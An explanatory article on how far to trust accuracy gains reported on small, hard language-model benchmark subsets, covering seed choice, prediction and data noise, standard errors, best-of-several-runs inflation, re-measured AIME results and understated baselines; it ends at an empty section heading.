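# How far to trust accuracy gains reported on small, hard benchmark subsets

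## What an accuracy gain on a small set of questions measures

Researchers compare language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A model's accuracy is the share it gets right. Many papers and model releases report accuracy on only a few dozen or a few hundred difficult questions, sometimes from a single run, and present a gain of several percentage points as evidence that a new model or method is better. The strength of that evidence depends on how much accuracy could have changed even if the new model or method were no better, and on how the researchers chose the questions and the run.

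A team might typically report that its new method raises a model's accuracy from 54% to 61% on 100 hard questions, in a single run with seed 42. That is a gain of seven questions. The team doesn't say where the 100 questions came from, which random choices the seed controlled, or how many other runs it made.

### Why the sets are small and hard

The 100 questions are an evaluation subset, a fixed selection of a benchmark's questions on which researchers report accuracy. A difficulty filter is a rule that makes the subset "hard" by keeping only questions judged difficult, often because some model failed them.

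Easy questions no longer help to compare good models once all of them answer correctly. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models score near the ceiling and the differences between them are too small to tell from noise. It found marked saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks it examined. Developers have reacted by moving to harder tests. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), several recent reports on leading models omit the general-knowledge test MMLU and the mathematics test MATH-500 and favour newer tests such as GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

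Dropping the easy questions also makes a gain look larger. Suppose the 100 hard questions came from a benchmark of 1,000, and the model solves the other 900 with or without the new method. The same seven extra correct answers are then a gain of 0.7 percentage points on the whole benchmark and 7 on the subset.

Cost is another reason to test on fewer questions. In agentic benchmarks, a model works through each task in many steps, reading files, running commands and revising its approach, and *EarlyEval* (2026) attributes the expense of such tests to those steps. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks, and that one pass of a leading model through a single benchmark, GAIA, can cost $2,829. On modest hardware, even simpler questions can take too long to run in full. The full set of tests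 planned for *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) would have taken about 200 days, so the researchers drew random subsets, including 200 of the 1,319 questions in the school-mathematics test GSM8K, and finished in about seven days.

The habit of running each model once has a similar origin. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for models that operate a computer, runs each model once, as its predecessor OSWorld did. It says OSWorld probably did so because a run can cost thousands of dollars and because, with more than 300 independent tasks, the score should vary little from run to run.

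### Three things a seed can set

Computers make random choices with a generator that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence of choices. "Seed 42" could refer to any of three different settings.

An evaluation seed sets the random choices made while a finished model writes its answers. A language model writes text piece by piece, usually picking each piece at random according to probabilities it has computed, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. A training seed sets random choices made while the model is still learning. According to *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022), it typically controls the starting values of the model's parameters, which training examples the model sees together, and which of its units the training procedure temporarily switches off. A subset seed sets which questions the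 researchers draw into the evaluation subset.

A study can use one number in several of these roles. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) used the seed 1234 to choose its evaluation questions. It also passed 1234 to the program that generated the answers, where the seed had no effect because the model was set to always take the most probable next piece of text ("greedy decoding" or "temperature 0"). A reader told only that the study used seed 1234 would not know whether another seed could have changed the result.

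Changing the questions and the seed together can also spoil a comparison. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tested two self-improvement methods under three seeds, but ran seed 0 on a full set of problems and the other two seeds on a subsample of 175. A difference between seeds could therefore have come from the different problems, so the researchers recounted seed 0 on the same 175. On those problems, one of the methods, which relies on majority votes, gained 20 problems and lost 11 under seed 0, but gained 19 and lost 29 under seed 1, so changing the seed alone turned a net gain into a net loss.

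Fixing a seed doesn't guarantee that a run can be repeated exactly. Even greedy decoding, which involves no random choice, can give different answers on different machines. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tried twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (how many requests the machine handles together) and found that the outputs diverged. Batch size changes with the load on shared servers, and Thinking Machines Lab considers this the main reason that hosted models answer inconsistently (quoted in Willison, 2025). These differences can noticeably change benchmark scores. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), the same model with the same prompt scored anywhere from 61.0% to 64.3% on GSM8K questions, and 9.8% of the answers switched between right and wrong across some pairs of runs.

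Even if a result were perfectly repeatable, it might not be typical. If the method in the invented claim scores between 53% and 62% depending on the evaluation seed, then fixing the seed at 42 ensures that everyone who repeats the run gets the same score, but that score could be anywhere in the range.

Bethard reviewed 85 papers on language processing and found that 24 used a single fixed seed, which he classes as risky. He objects partly because he treats the training seed as a setting to tune, so an arbitrary seed will tend to understate the best model a method can produce. For someone who wants to know what the method usually achieves, the problem is simpler: one seed gives only one score and doesn't show how much scores vary between seeds.

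### Noise from the answers and noise from the questions

Benchmark scores are subject to two sources of chance variation. Prediction noise arises because the same model answers the same questions differently from run to run. Data noise arises because the score depends on which questions of a given kind the benchmark happens to include. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), the source of both terms, also counts some effects of prompts and training seeds as prediction noise. Here it is more useful to limit the term to variation between runs of a finished model under an unchanged set-up.

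Data noise is harder to see than prediction noise because repeated runs on the same questions don't reveal it. Wang gives the example of 100 true-or-false questions on which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52, with each model giving the same answers on every run, so there is no prediction noise. But if A has an even chance of knowing the answer to a question drawn from the wider pool, the number it gets right has a standard deviation of five across different sets of 100 questions, and B's lead of two is well within that variation.

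Whether data noise matters depends on what the claim is about. Some claims concern only the specific questions tested, such as those in a driving-theory test with a published question list or a handful of famous unsolved problems. Wang accepts that prediction noise is then the only noise to measure. Most benchmark claims are broader. A team that reports 61% on 100 hard questions normally wants readers to conclude that the method helps with hard questions in general. Miller (2024) makes this explicit in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* by treating a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population. If the questions were filtered by difficulty, that population includes only questions that would pass the filter.

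### The standard error of one score

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates. For a score from one run, with each answer either right or wrong, Miller gives it as

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the accuracy as a fraction and n the number of questions. At 54% accuracy and 100 questions, p(1 − p) is 0.54 × 0.46 = 0.2484; dividing by 100 and taking the square root gives 0.0498, or about 5 percentage points. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side is the conventional 95% confidence interval.

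| Questions | A test of this size | Standard error at 54% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One year of the AIME mathematics competition | 9.1 points | ±17.8 points |
| 100 | The invented claim | 5.0 points | ±9.8 points |
| 198 | GPQA Diamond | 3.5 points | ±6.9 points |
| 500 | SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks | 2.2 points | ±4.4 points |

The standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many questions. The difference between two scores is noisier than either score. If the 54% and the 61% came from separate sets of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference would be 7.0 points, the same size as the reported gain, and two equally good methods would differ by at least that much in either direction nearly a third of the time. Both scores come from the same questions, which allows a more sensitive test on the paired answers,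 but running it requires the result for each question, and the team has published only the two percentages.

Accuracy on a small set of questions is imprecise even when the questions are hard. For a given number of questions, the standard error is largest at 50% accuracy, where p(1 − p) peaks. If a model scores 95% on a full benchmark and 54% on a hard subset, the standard error for 100 questions rises from 2.2 points to 5.0. Wang considers the argument that very hard tasks are exempt from this concern because nobody can guess the answer. The argument holds for a problem so difficult that a single success would be remarkable. Once models succeed on a fair share of the tasks, however, each task yields one right-or-wrong result like any other question, and the standard error is calculated the same way.

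The formula covers both data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from randomness in the model's answers. How much each contributes depends on the questions' solve rates. A question's solve rate is the share of repeated attempts in which the model answers it correctly. In a case Miller works through, with solve rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, data noise accounts for one third of the variance and prediction noise for two thirds. On 100 questions, that makes about 2.9 points of data noise and 4.1 points of prediction noise, which combine to 5.0 because the squares add. If the team ran the model on every question four times and averaged the scores, the total variance would fall by half. Further runs would reduce it by less and less, because the 2.9 points of data noise would remain.

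The same case gives a rough check on the reasoning in *OSWorld-Pro*. With 300 tasks, prediction noise alone would be about 2.4 points, which is small compared with the gap between a weak model and a strong one, but not compared with the gains that many papers report. Observed scores vary about as much as the formula predicts. The research group Epoch AI ran the open model gpt-oss on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures and got averages from 74% to 80%. It judged the differences not statistically significant and saw variation of that size even when it didn't change the set-up.

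### Choosing the best of several scores

The arithmetic so far assumes that the team made one run and reported it. If the team instead made several runs and reported the best, the reported score would tend to be too high, partly because of luck. When K scores are independent and share the same roughly normal distribution, the highest is on average about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean when K is 2, 1.54 when K is 10, and 1.87 when K is 20. Statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse.

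Repeated runs on the same 100 questions differ only by prediction noise. If its standard deviation is 4.1 points, as in Miller's case, the best of two runs would overstate the method's accuracy by 2.3 points on average, the best of ten by 6.3 and the best of twenty by 7.6. A method that did nothing could therefore produce the reported rise of seven points if somebody tried between ten and twenty evaluation seeds and kept the best one. In the description "run once with seed 42", only the word "once" rules this out.

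*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) applies the same idea to Arena, a public ranking of chat models, by estimating what a company would gain from submitting identical copies of one model and keeping the best result. It estimates that with 50 copies, noise with a standard deviation of 6.34 points would produce a gain of 17.7 points on Arena's scale. Its formula for K copies, the standard deviation times √(2 ln K), is an approximation for large K and overestimates the gain when K is small. At K = 10, it gives 2.15 standard deviations, while the correct figure is 1.54.

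Reporting the best of several runs inflates a score only if the score varies between runs. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured this inflation on nearly 2,000 datasets from general machine learning, using AUC, a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For random forests, a method that involves random choices, reporting the best of five seeds instead of the average added 0.012, and the best of a hundred added 0.026. For logistic regression, which gives the same result whatever the seed, the gain was zero for every number of seeds tried.

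Part of the best-scoring run's lead can be real if the runs used different training seeds, because each seed produces a different model and some models are better than others. If only the evaluation seed changed, the lead is entirely due to chance, because every run tested the same model.

Using more questions reduces noise, but it reduces only some of the selection bias, which is error from choosing questions, runs or models in a way related to the result. The part of the winner's curse that comes from having too few questions does shrink. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) shows that among closely matched models it falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks roughly halve it. But if a hundred teams each publish the best of ten runs, averaging their results gives a very precise figure that is still 1.54 standard deviations too high. Similarly,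 if the questions are chosen because a base model failed them once, the model will get some of them right on a second attempt (regression to the mean), whether there are one hundred questions or ten thousand.

The remedy is to score the chosen model on data that played no part in the choice. Bethard considers it safe to pick the best training seed on a separate validation set, because the test questions are then used only to score the chosen model. For the invented claim, one more run under a new seed fixed in advance would remove the advantage of having picked seed 42, but the new score would be as noisy as any single run on 100 questions.

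## Thirty competition problems and the evaluation seed: the AIME results

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a yearly contest for strong secondary-school students, with two papers of fifteen problems each. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a computer can mark it and guessing rarely helps. In 2025, the thirty problems from the 2024 contest (AIME'24) became a standard test in papers on reinforcement learning. In such training, a model attempts many problems, and the behaviour that earns a reward, usually for a correct final answer, is strengthened. Each AIME'24 problem is worth 3.3 percentage points of accuracy.

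Many of the papers started with the same base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek had made by training a small model on worked solutions from its much larger model R1. Several teams trained this base model further, tested the result on AIME'24 and reported scores 5 to 18 points above the base model's.

### Reported and re-measured scores

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) examined how well such gains hold up. They first ran nine models 20 times each on AIME'24 and two other mathematics tests, changing only the evaluation seed. They then retested the published models using the same software and type of processor, with sampling settings tuned for each model. They averaged each AIME score over ten seeds to estimate pass@1, the accuracy to expect when a model gets one attempt per question. The base model went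 through the same procedure as a frozen control, an unchanged model whose scores show what noise alone produces.

The table compares the developers' published scores with the re-measured ones, in per cent. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation across seeds.

| Model | Published, AIME'24 | Runs behind the published score | Re-measured, AIME'24 | Re-measured, AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
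| Base model | 28.9 | 64 | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 32 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| II-Thought | 34.2 | 64 | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 |
| FastCuRL | 43.1 | 16 | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 16 | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The base model scored almost exactly what DeepSeek had published, so the new set-up wasn't harder for every model. The trained models scored lower than reported. Open-RS3's lead over the base model fell from 17.8 points to 1.0. DeepScaleR and FastCuRL had each led by 14.2 points, and their leads fell to 8.3 and 7.6 respectively.

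Lucky seeds don't explain these drops well. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so an average of 16 runs varies fairly little. Allowing for noise in both the published and the re-measured averages, we find that DeepScaleR's drop of 6.1 points is 2.3 standard errors and FastCuRL's drop of 6.8 points is 3.9. Only II-Thought's drop, at about one standard error, looks like ordinary noise.

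Open-RS3's published score of 46.7% is odder. Hochlehnert and colleagues list 32 runs behind it, but it equals exactly 14 problems out of 30, and an average of 32 runs would land on a whole number of problems only about one time in 32. The score looks more like the result of a single run. But given the re-measured mean and standard deviation, even the best of twenty runs would average only about 38%, so something else in the original evaluation probably differed. The possible causes Hochlehnert and colleagues found include temperature, which moved some models' scores by up to 15 points, and the choice of computer cluster, which moved one Open-RS model's AIME'24 score by up to 8 points across five clusters.

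### What the seed alone could do

A team that wanted a better AIME score, or that simply stopped testing after a good run, could have had one without training anything. The best of ten runs lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. For the unchanged base model, that gives

28.7 + 1.54 × 4.8 = 36.1

or about the re-measured score of FastCuRL.

*Evaluation is All You Need* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports 64 single runs of the same base model, which allow a check on this arithmetic. Scores ranged from 20.0% to 43.3%, with a mean of 31.2% and a standard deviation of 5.9 points. If the first 60 runs are split into six successive blocks of ten, the best runs from each block average 39.4%, while the formula predicts 40.3%. Three runs reached 43.3%, just above the published scores of DeepScaleR and FastCuRL.

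These standard deviations are smaller than some that Hochlehnert and colleagues mention in their text, which range from 5 to 15 points across seeds. For 30 independent answers, however, the expected standard deviation can't exceed √(0.5 × 0.5/30), or 9.1 points, and it reaches that only if the model has an even chance on every problem. Real models nearly always solve some problems and never solve others, which lowers the figure. The caption of the chart behind their statement describes the same 15 points as "variation", so the number is probably the distance between high and low scores. The better figures to use are the standard deviations in the table of re-measured results, which run from 0 to 8.9 points on AIME'24.

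With them, a reader can test DeepScaleR's gain. The two averages differ by 8.3 points, and the standard error of that difference is

√((6.6² + 4.8²)/10) = 2.6

so the gain is 3.2 standard errors. Two equally good models would rarely differ by that much through their seeds. FastCuRL's smaller gain is 3.7 standard errors because its scores varied less. II-Thought's is 1.4 and Open-RS3's 0.5, neither of which is distinguishable from nothing. All of these figures treat the thirty problems as fixed and leave out data noise.

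Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running tests as small as AIME with at least ten seeds and reporting the mean and standard deviation. They chose this number by repeatedly sampling from their runs, which showed that the average was still unsteady with two runs but had settled considerably by ten. Whether ten is enough depends on the size of the gain. With a standard deviation of 6 points, ten runs per model give a standard error of 2.7 points for the difference between two models. That is usually enough to detect a gain of 8 points, but not one of 3. Each model would need 32 runs for a 3-point gain to equal even two standard errors.

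Zhu and colleagues turn the question round and calculate the number of runs from the precision wanted. If s is the standard deviation between runs and ε the acceptable error, then

N ≥ (z × s/ε)²

where z is 1.645 for a 90% confidence interval. For the 1.5B base model on AIME'24 and an error of one point, they arrived at 93 runs. The same model needed only 26 on GPQA Diamond, which has more questions. They object to the habit of always averaging 16, 32 or 64 runs, since a number that suits one benchmark may be too small for another.

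### The following year's problems

A gain that appears in every run on the same thirty problems can still fail to appear on thirty different ones. Hochlehnert and colleagues also tested the models on the new problems from the 2025 contest.

DeepScaleR's gain carried over almost in full, at 8.0 points or 3.7 standard errors. FastCuRL's shrank from 7.6 to 4.7 points, and Hochlehnert and colleagues count it among the gains that didn't carry over significantly. By the calculation above, though, the smaller gain is still 2.3 standard errors, so a smaller real improvement is quite possible.

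The clearest failures came from a different base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had trained heavily on mathematics. A reinforcement-learning method called LIMR raised its AIME'24 score from 20.7% to 30.7%, a gain of more than six standard errors. On AIME'25, the trained model scored 7.8%, below the base model's 8.7%. Another method, Oat-Zero, gained 7.3 points on AIME'24 but only 0.1 on AIME'25. Running more seeds on AIME'24 would only have made LIMR's gain there look more certain.

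The gains from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, mostly held up on AIME'25, although the exam was harder for nearly every model and even a real gain might shrink on harder problems. Four of the six fine-tuned 7B models beat their instruction-trained starting point by more on AIME'25 than on AIME'24. OpenThinker, for example, led by 18.2 points on AIME'24 and 18.7 on AIME'25. The two strongest models kept most of their lead, which fell from 36.0 to 28.2 points for OpenR1 and from 40.7 to 33.7 for OpenThinker2. OpenThinker2 scored lower than its predecessor OpenThinker on MATH-500, 81.6% against 88.3%. Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect that the choice of training data favoured some tests over others.

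They conclude that supervised fine-tuning generalises better than reinforcement learning. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because OpenThinker learned from the solutions of a much stronger model, whereas the small DeepSeek base model had already received that kind of training before its reinforcement learning began. Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, was also an exception among the reinforcement-learning models, rising from 3.3% to 19.7% on AIME'24 and from 0% to 15.7% on AIME'25. The results are therefore better evidence about particular training recipes than about reinforcement learning in general.

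### Sixteen runs with one seed

Averaging helps only if the runs differ. Zhu and colleagues picked 16 seeds at random and ran each model 16 times with each seed. For the 1.5B base model, the average never changed after the first run in 37 of 48 cases (16 seeds on three benchmarks), and it stopped changing after the second run in the other 11. An accurately reported average of 16 runs could therefore contain little more information than a single run.

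Between seeds, the same model's AIME'24 score ranged from 18.3% to 36.7%. The 7B model in the same family ranged from 41.7% to 65.0%, enough to reverse its ranking against the 14B model. Over 64 runs without a fixed seed, the 7B model averaged 54.4% and the 14B model 69.2%, but under seed 7716 the 7B model scored 65.0% and the 14B model 62.7%. Giving both models the same seed doesn't make the comparison fair, because the same random numbers select different words as soon as the models' texts differ.

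Zhu and colleagues also varied details that papers seldom mention. Some online versions of the AIME problems include the diagrams as drawing code, and others omit them. Switching versions changed scores by up to 3.9 points, and models mostly did better with the diagrams. Putting the instruction to reason step by step before the question instead of after it changed the main DeepSeek models' scores by no more than 2 points.

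The researchers repeated the unchanged evaluation and used the difference between the two 64-run averages as a noise baseline for judging which of these effects matter. That baseline is too low, almost certainly because the repeats reused the same random choices. On AIME'24 the difference was 0.0 points for 18 of the 20 models, but two independent 64-run averages should typically differ by about a point. With a more realistic standard error of one point, the effect of moving the instruction could be noise, but the 3.9-point effect of changing the problem version is hard to dismiss.

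A larger effect came from the order of the answer options on GPQA Diamond, which, unlike AIME, is multiple choice. Some testing programs always list the correct answer first. Zhu and colleagues used that order for their main results and found that moving the correct answer to another position, or placing it at random, generally lowered scores, often by more than 5 points. With the correct answer always first, the 1.5B model scored 40.3%, compared with DeepSeek's published figure of 33.8%. If a new model were tested with the correct answer first and an old one were not, the new model could score that much higher without being more capable.

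### The same seed on different hardware

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* why neither a fixed seed nor greedy decoding guarantees the same answers on different machines. A later version of the paper is titled *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. BF16, a common 16-bit format for running language models, can't represent any number between 1 and about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 gives about 0.0043, and adding that to 1 rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 and 0.0027 are instead added to 1 one at a time, each sum rounds back down to 1. A model performs a very large number of such additions, and their order depends on the hardware and the batch size.

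The differences are tiny, but they can change which word the model picks when two candidates are almost equally probable. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one machine set-up. On another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Under greedy decoding, the two outputs diverged at that word, and the text after it continued from different words. Models that reason at length before answering have many points where this can happen.

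Across twelve combinations of hardware and batch size, the greedy AIME'24 score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 points in BF16 and zero in FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer rounding. For a model of similar size that doesn't reason at length, the BF16 figure was 1.7 points. This matters for papers that rely on one greedy run because they assume it has no noise. Hochlehnert and colleagues list Oat-Zero and LIMO, a fine-tuned 32B model, as originally tested with a single greedy run.

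When models sample their answers at random, changing the hardware seems to have much the same effect as changing the seed. Yuan and colleagues averaged 16 sampled runs of the 7B model on each of six set-ups and found that the averages had a standard deviation of 1.7 points in BF16. They attribute this largely to rounding. But Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a seed-to-seed standard deviation of 6.3 points for this model, which would by itself give averages of 16 runs a standard deviation of 6.3/√16, or 1.6 points. If hardware changes do act like seed changes, averaging over enough runs reduces the noise from both, and no separate correction for hardware is needed.

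Yuan and colleagues recommend repeated sampling with error bars where a team has enough compute, and FP32 for anyone who reports a single greedy run. FP32 takes twice the memory and time of BF16. Their alternative stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32, which uses about a third less memory than FP32. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a correction with less overhead, which slows small batches by less than 4% but doesn't guarantee identical outputs.

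### Baselines measured too low

Understating a model's accuracy before training inflates the reported gain as much as overstating its accuracy afterward. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu audited seven widely shared reinforcement-learning papers, including one on training a model with a single example and three on rewarding a model for its own confidence. They compared the accuracy each paper reported for the model before reinforcement learning with the accuracy in its developer's documentation or in a study by Hochlehnert and colleagues, including Prabhu.

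In most of the papers the baseline was too low, and in several the trained model scored lower than others had measured for the untrained one. The auditors suggest that some evaluations used an unsuitable temperature or cut answers off too early, and that others marked correct answers wrong because they weren't in the expected format. If training then teaches the model that format, its accuracy rises even though its mathematics hasn't improved.

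The audit's first example, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards and, for comparison, with random ones. On MATH-500, the correct rewards raised accuracy by 29.1 points and the random ones by 21.4, from a baseline of 49.4%. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured the same untrained model at 64.3%. From that baseline, the gains would be 14.2 and 6.5 points. The standard deviation between seeds was only half a point, so repeating the original evaluation under ten seeds would have given about the same low baseline each time.

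That subtraction is weak, however, because the final score comes from one set-up and the corrected baseline from another. The better set-up might have raised the trained model's score too, in which case the original gain would hold. The auditors couldn't tell because they compared published numbers and didn't run the models. Their result shows that the size of the gains is unknown, but not that the gains are false.

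Shao and colleagues supply much of the missing evidence in an appendix on prompts. Before any training, their model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 with its default prompt, 63.2% with a prompt from another project, 61.6% with the one Hochlehnert and colleagues used, and 68.8% with a passage of meaningless placeholder Latin. They then repeated the training with each prompt. Models trained and tested with the default prompt ended at similar accuracy to those trained and tested with the 63.2% prompt. The second group started 13.8 points higher, so its gain must be about 13.8 points smaller, which supports the audit on this point.

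The idea that answer format was the main cause has less support. The prompt from Hochlehnert and colleagues produced the highest share of readable answers, 93.1%, but the Latin passage produced higher accuracy with only 84.1% readable. Shao and colleagues point instead to the Qwen model's habit of often reasoning in program code that it can't run. Its accuracy was 60.9% on answers with code and 28.0% on those without, and training made answers with code more common even when the rewards were random. Adding a sentence to the prompt that asked for Python raised accuracy by 15 points with no training. In the blog post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team accepts that this sensitivity to prompts makes baselines from different papers hard to compare.

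Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, avoided the audit's weakness by marking the same stored answers twice. Many marking programs look for the final answer inside a LaTeX box command. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, such programs measured an average gain of 22.5 points across four pairs of 7B models, each a base model and a version trained by reinforcement learning. A program that also recognised answers stated in ordinary text measured a gain of 4.0 points on the same outputs, and Lyu attributes 82% of the pooled gain to format. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, where both kinds of model already boxed nearly all their readable answers, format had almost no effect on the gain measured by programs that read the last box.

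Random rewards also provide a control for AIME. Shao and colleagues found that training with them raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME'24 by 10.2 points, about the same gain as LIMR showed with the same base model in tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues. The set-ups differed, so the two gains are only roughly comparable. On AIME'25, Shao and colleagues found that the gains from random and other faulty rewards largely vanished, while correct rewards kept a clear advantage. They suggest that the training brings out knowledge the model already has, and that the newer problems are further from that knowledge.

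*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes a simpler explanation, that the model had already seen the older test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for the similar-sized Llama3.1-8B. The review still treats the cause as open, partly because later work found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family, but it warns that tests older than the model can make any reward look useful. For a claim about AIME'24, a sensible check is therefore to run the base and trained models with the same prompt, under at least ten seeds each, on AIME'24 and on problems published after the base model's release. A newer AIME exam guards against memorisation but still has only thirty problems.

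### Reporting in 2026

Some of the criticism has changed how researchers work. Lyu's method needs only stored outputs and an ordinary computer, and it provides confidence intervals. *Checking the Checkers* treats a gain that does not hold on newer problems as a reason for doubt. But the February 2026 revision by Shao and colleagues and the version of *Spurious Rewards* for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML still give the random-reward gain as 21.4 points, a figure based on the 49.4% baseline.

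Small differences can be misread even when scores are averaged over several runs. The original *Spurious Rewards* preprint averages eight attempts on AIME and warns that differences below about 2 points may not be significant. Hochlehnert and colleagues found a seed-to-seed standard deviation of 3.8 points for the untrained model. With that much variation, the difference between two eight-attempt averages has a standard error of 1.9 points, so it would have to reach nearly 4 points before seed noise became an unlikely explanation.

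## Error bars for benchmarks with few questions

Running a model on the same thirty AIME problems under many seeds measures prediction noise but not data noise. Miller gives formulas for error bars that cover both. Most of these formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell-shaped normal distribution, whatever the individual results look like. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that tens of questions are too few for this approximation, so the error bars come out too narrow. For many reported gains, choosing between Miller's formulas and theirs matters less than deciding which noise to count and comparing the models question by question.

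### Splitting the noise in one score

The law of total variance adds the two kinds of noise. If x is a question's solve rate, then with n questions and K runs on each,

variance of the score = [Var(x) + E(x(1 − x))/K] / n

Var(x), the variance of the solve rates across questions, produces the data noise. E(x(1 − x)), the average of x(1 − x) over the questions, produces the prediction noise. When K is 1, the two parts add up to p(1 − p)/n, the square of the ordinary standard error.

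A model's mean score and its standard deviation between seeds are therefore enough to separate seed noise from data noise in an AIME score. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a mean of 28.7% on AIME'24 for the small DeepSeek base model, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between seeds. The total noise in one run is √(0.287 × 0.713/30), or 8.26 points, so the data noise is √(8.26² − 4.8²), or 6.7 points.

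| Runs on each problem | Prediction noise | Data noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 points | 6.7 points | 8.3 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points | 6.7 points | 6.9 points |
| 64 | 0.6 points | 6.7 points | 6.7 points |

Averaging ten runs removes most of the prediction noise but only about a sixth of the total noise. The same model scored 6.4 points lower on AIME'25. This drop could easily come from the draw of problems rather than a harder contest, because scores on two sets of thirty problems from the same source would typically differ by about 9 points.

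The split is approximate, because a standard deviation from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter. Replacing the 4.8 points with the 5.9 that Zhu and colleagues found over 64 runs of the same model would lower the estimated data noise to 5.8 points. Wang recommends calculating prediction noise from the results on each question instead of from the overall scores. In a simulated test with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions.

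Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove prediction noise. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with solve rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature 0, it always gives its more probable answer, so every solve rate above one half becomes 1 and the rest become 0. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. One greedy run is then exactly as noisy as one sampled run, and averaging more runs no longer helps. The change can also move the score. If the solve rates run from 1/3 to 1, the average rises from 67% to 75%. Wang found a similar shift between prediction noise and data noise in real results on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Data noise dominated at temperature 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total stayed the same.

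### Counting answers instead of questions

The standard error of the DeepSeek model's accuracy over 64 runs on thirty problems depends on the scope of the claim. It is 0.6 points if the claim concerns only these thirty problems and 6.7 points if it concerns AIME problems in general. Using all 1,920 answers as the sample size in the standard-error formula gives 1.0 point, which is too large for the first claim and too small for the second by a factor of more than six.

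The formula assumes independent draws, and Miller points out that repeated answers to one question aren't independent. A researcher learns little more about a model's general ability from 64 failures on a problem it can't solve than from a few. The 1,920 answers carry about as much information as single answers to 45 different problems, based on the split above.

Related questions cause the same trouble. A reading test may ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage tends to miss all of them. Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error:

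SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here s̄ is the average score, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from the same group, and the sum includes every such pair in both orders. When a model tends to get whole groups right or wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. For Anthropic's models, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on the reading test DROP, and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages. On another reading test, RACE-H, it made little difference.

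*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the effect of drawing problems from fewer templates in GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns each template into many variants of one school mathematics problem. Over repeated draws of 100 problems, one small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The ordinary 95% interval was about as wide in both cases, so with ten templates it contained the right value only 51% of the time.

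By a textbook rule, if each source supplies m questions and ρ is the correlation between results from the same source, the variance of the average score grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, which makes the factor 7.7 for groups of ten. A hundred problems in such groups therefore give about as much precision as thirteen unrelated ones.

A correction based only on the tested questions needs many groups to work. When Qiu resampled whole templates from the ten in the test, the intervals still contained the right value only 85% of the time. Ordinary intervals widened using a value of ρ from other questions contained it 93% to 98% of the time for the concentrated sets.

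### When the normal approximation fails

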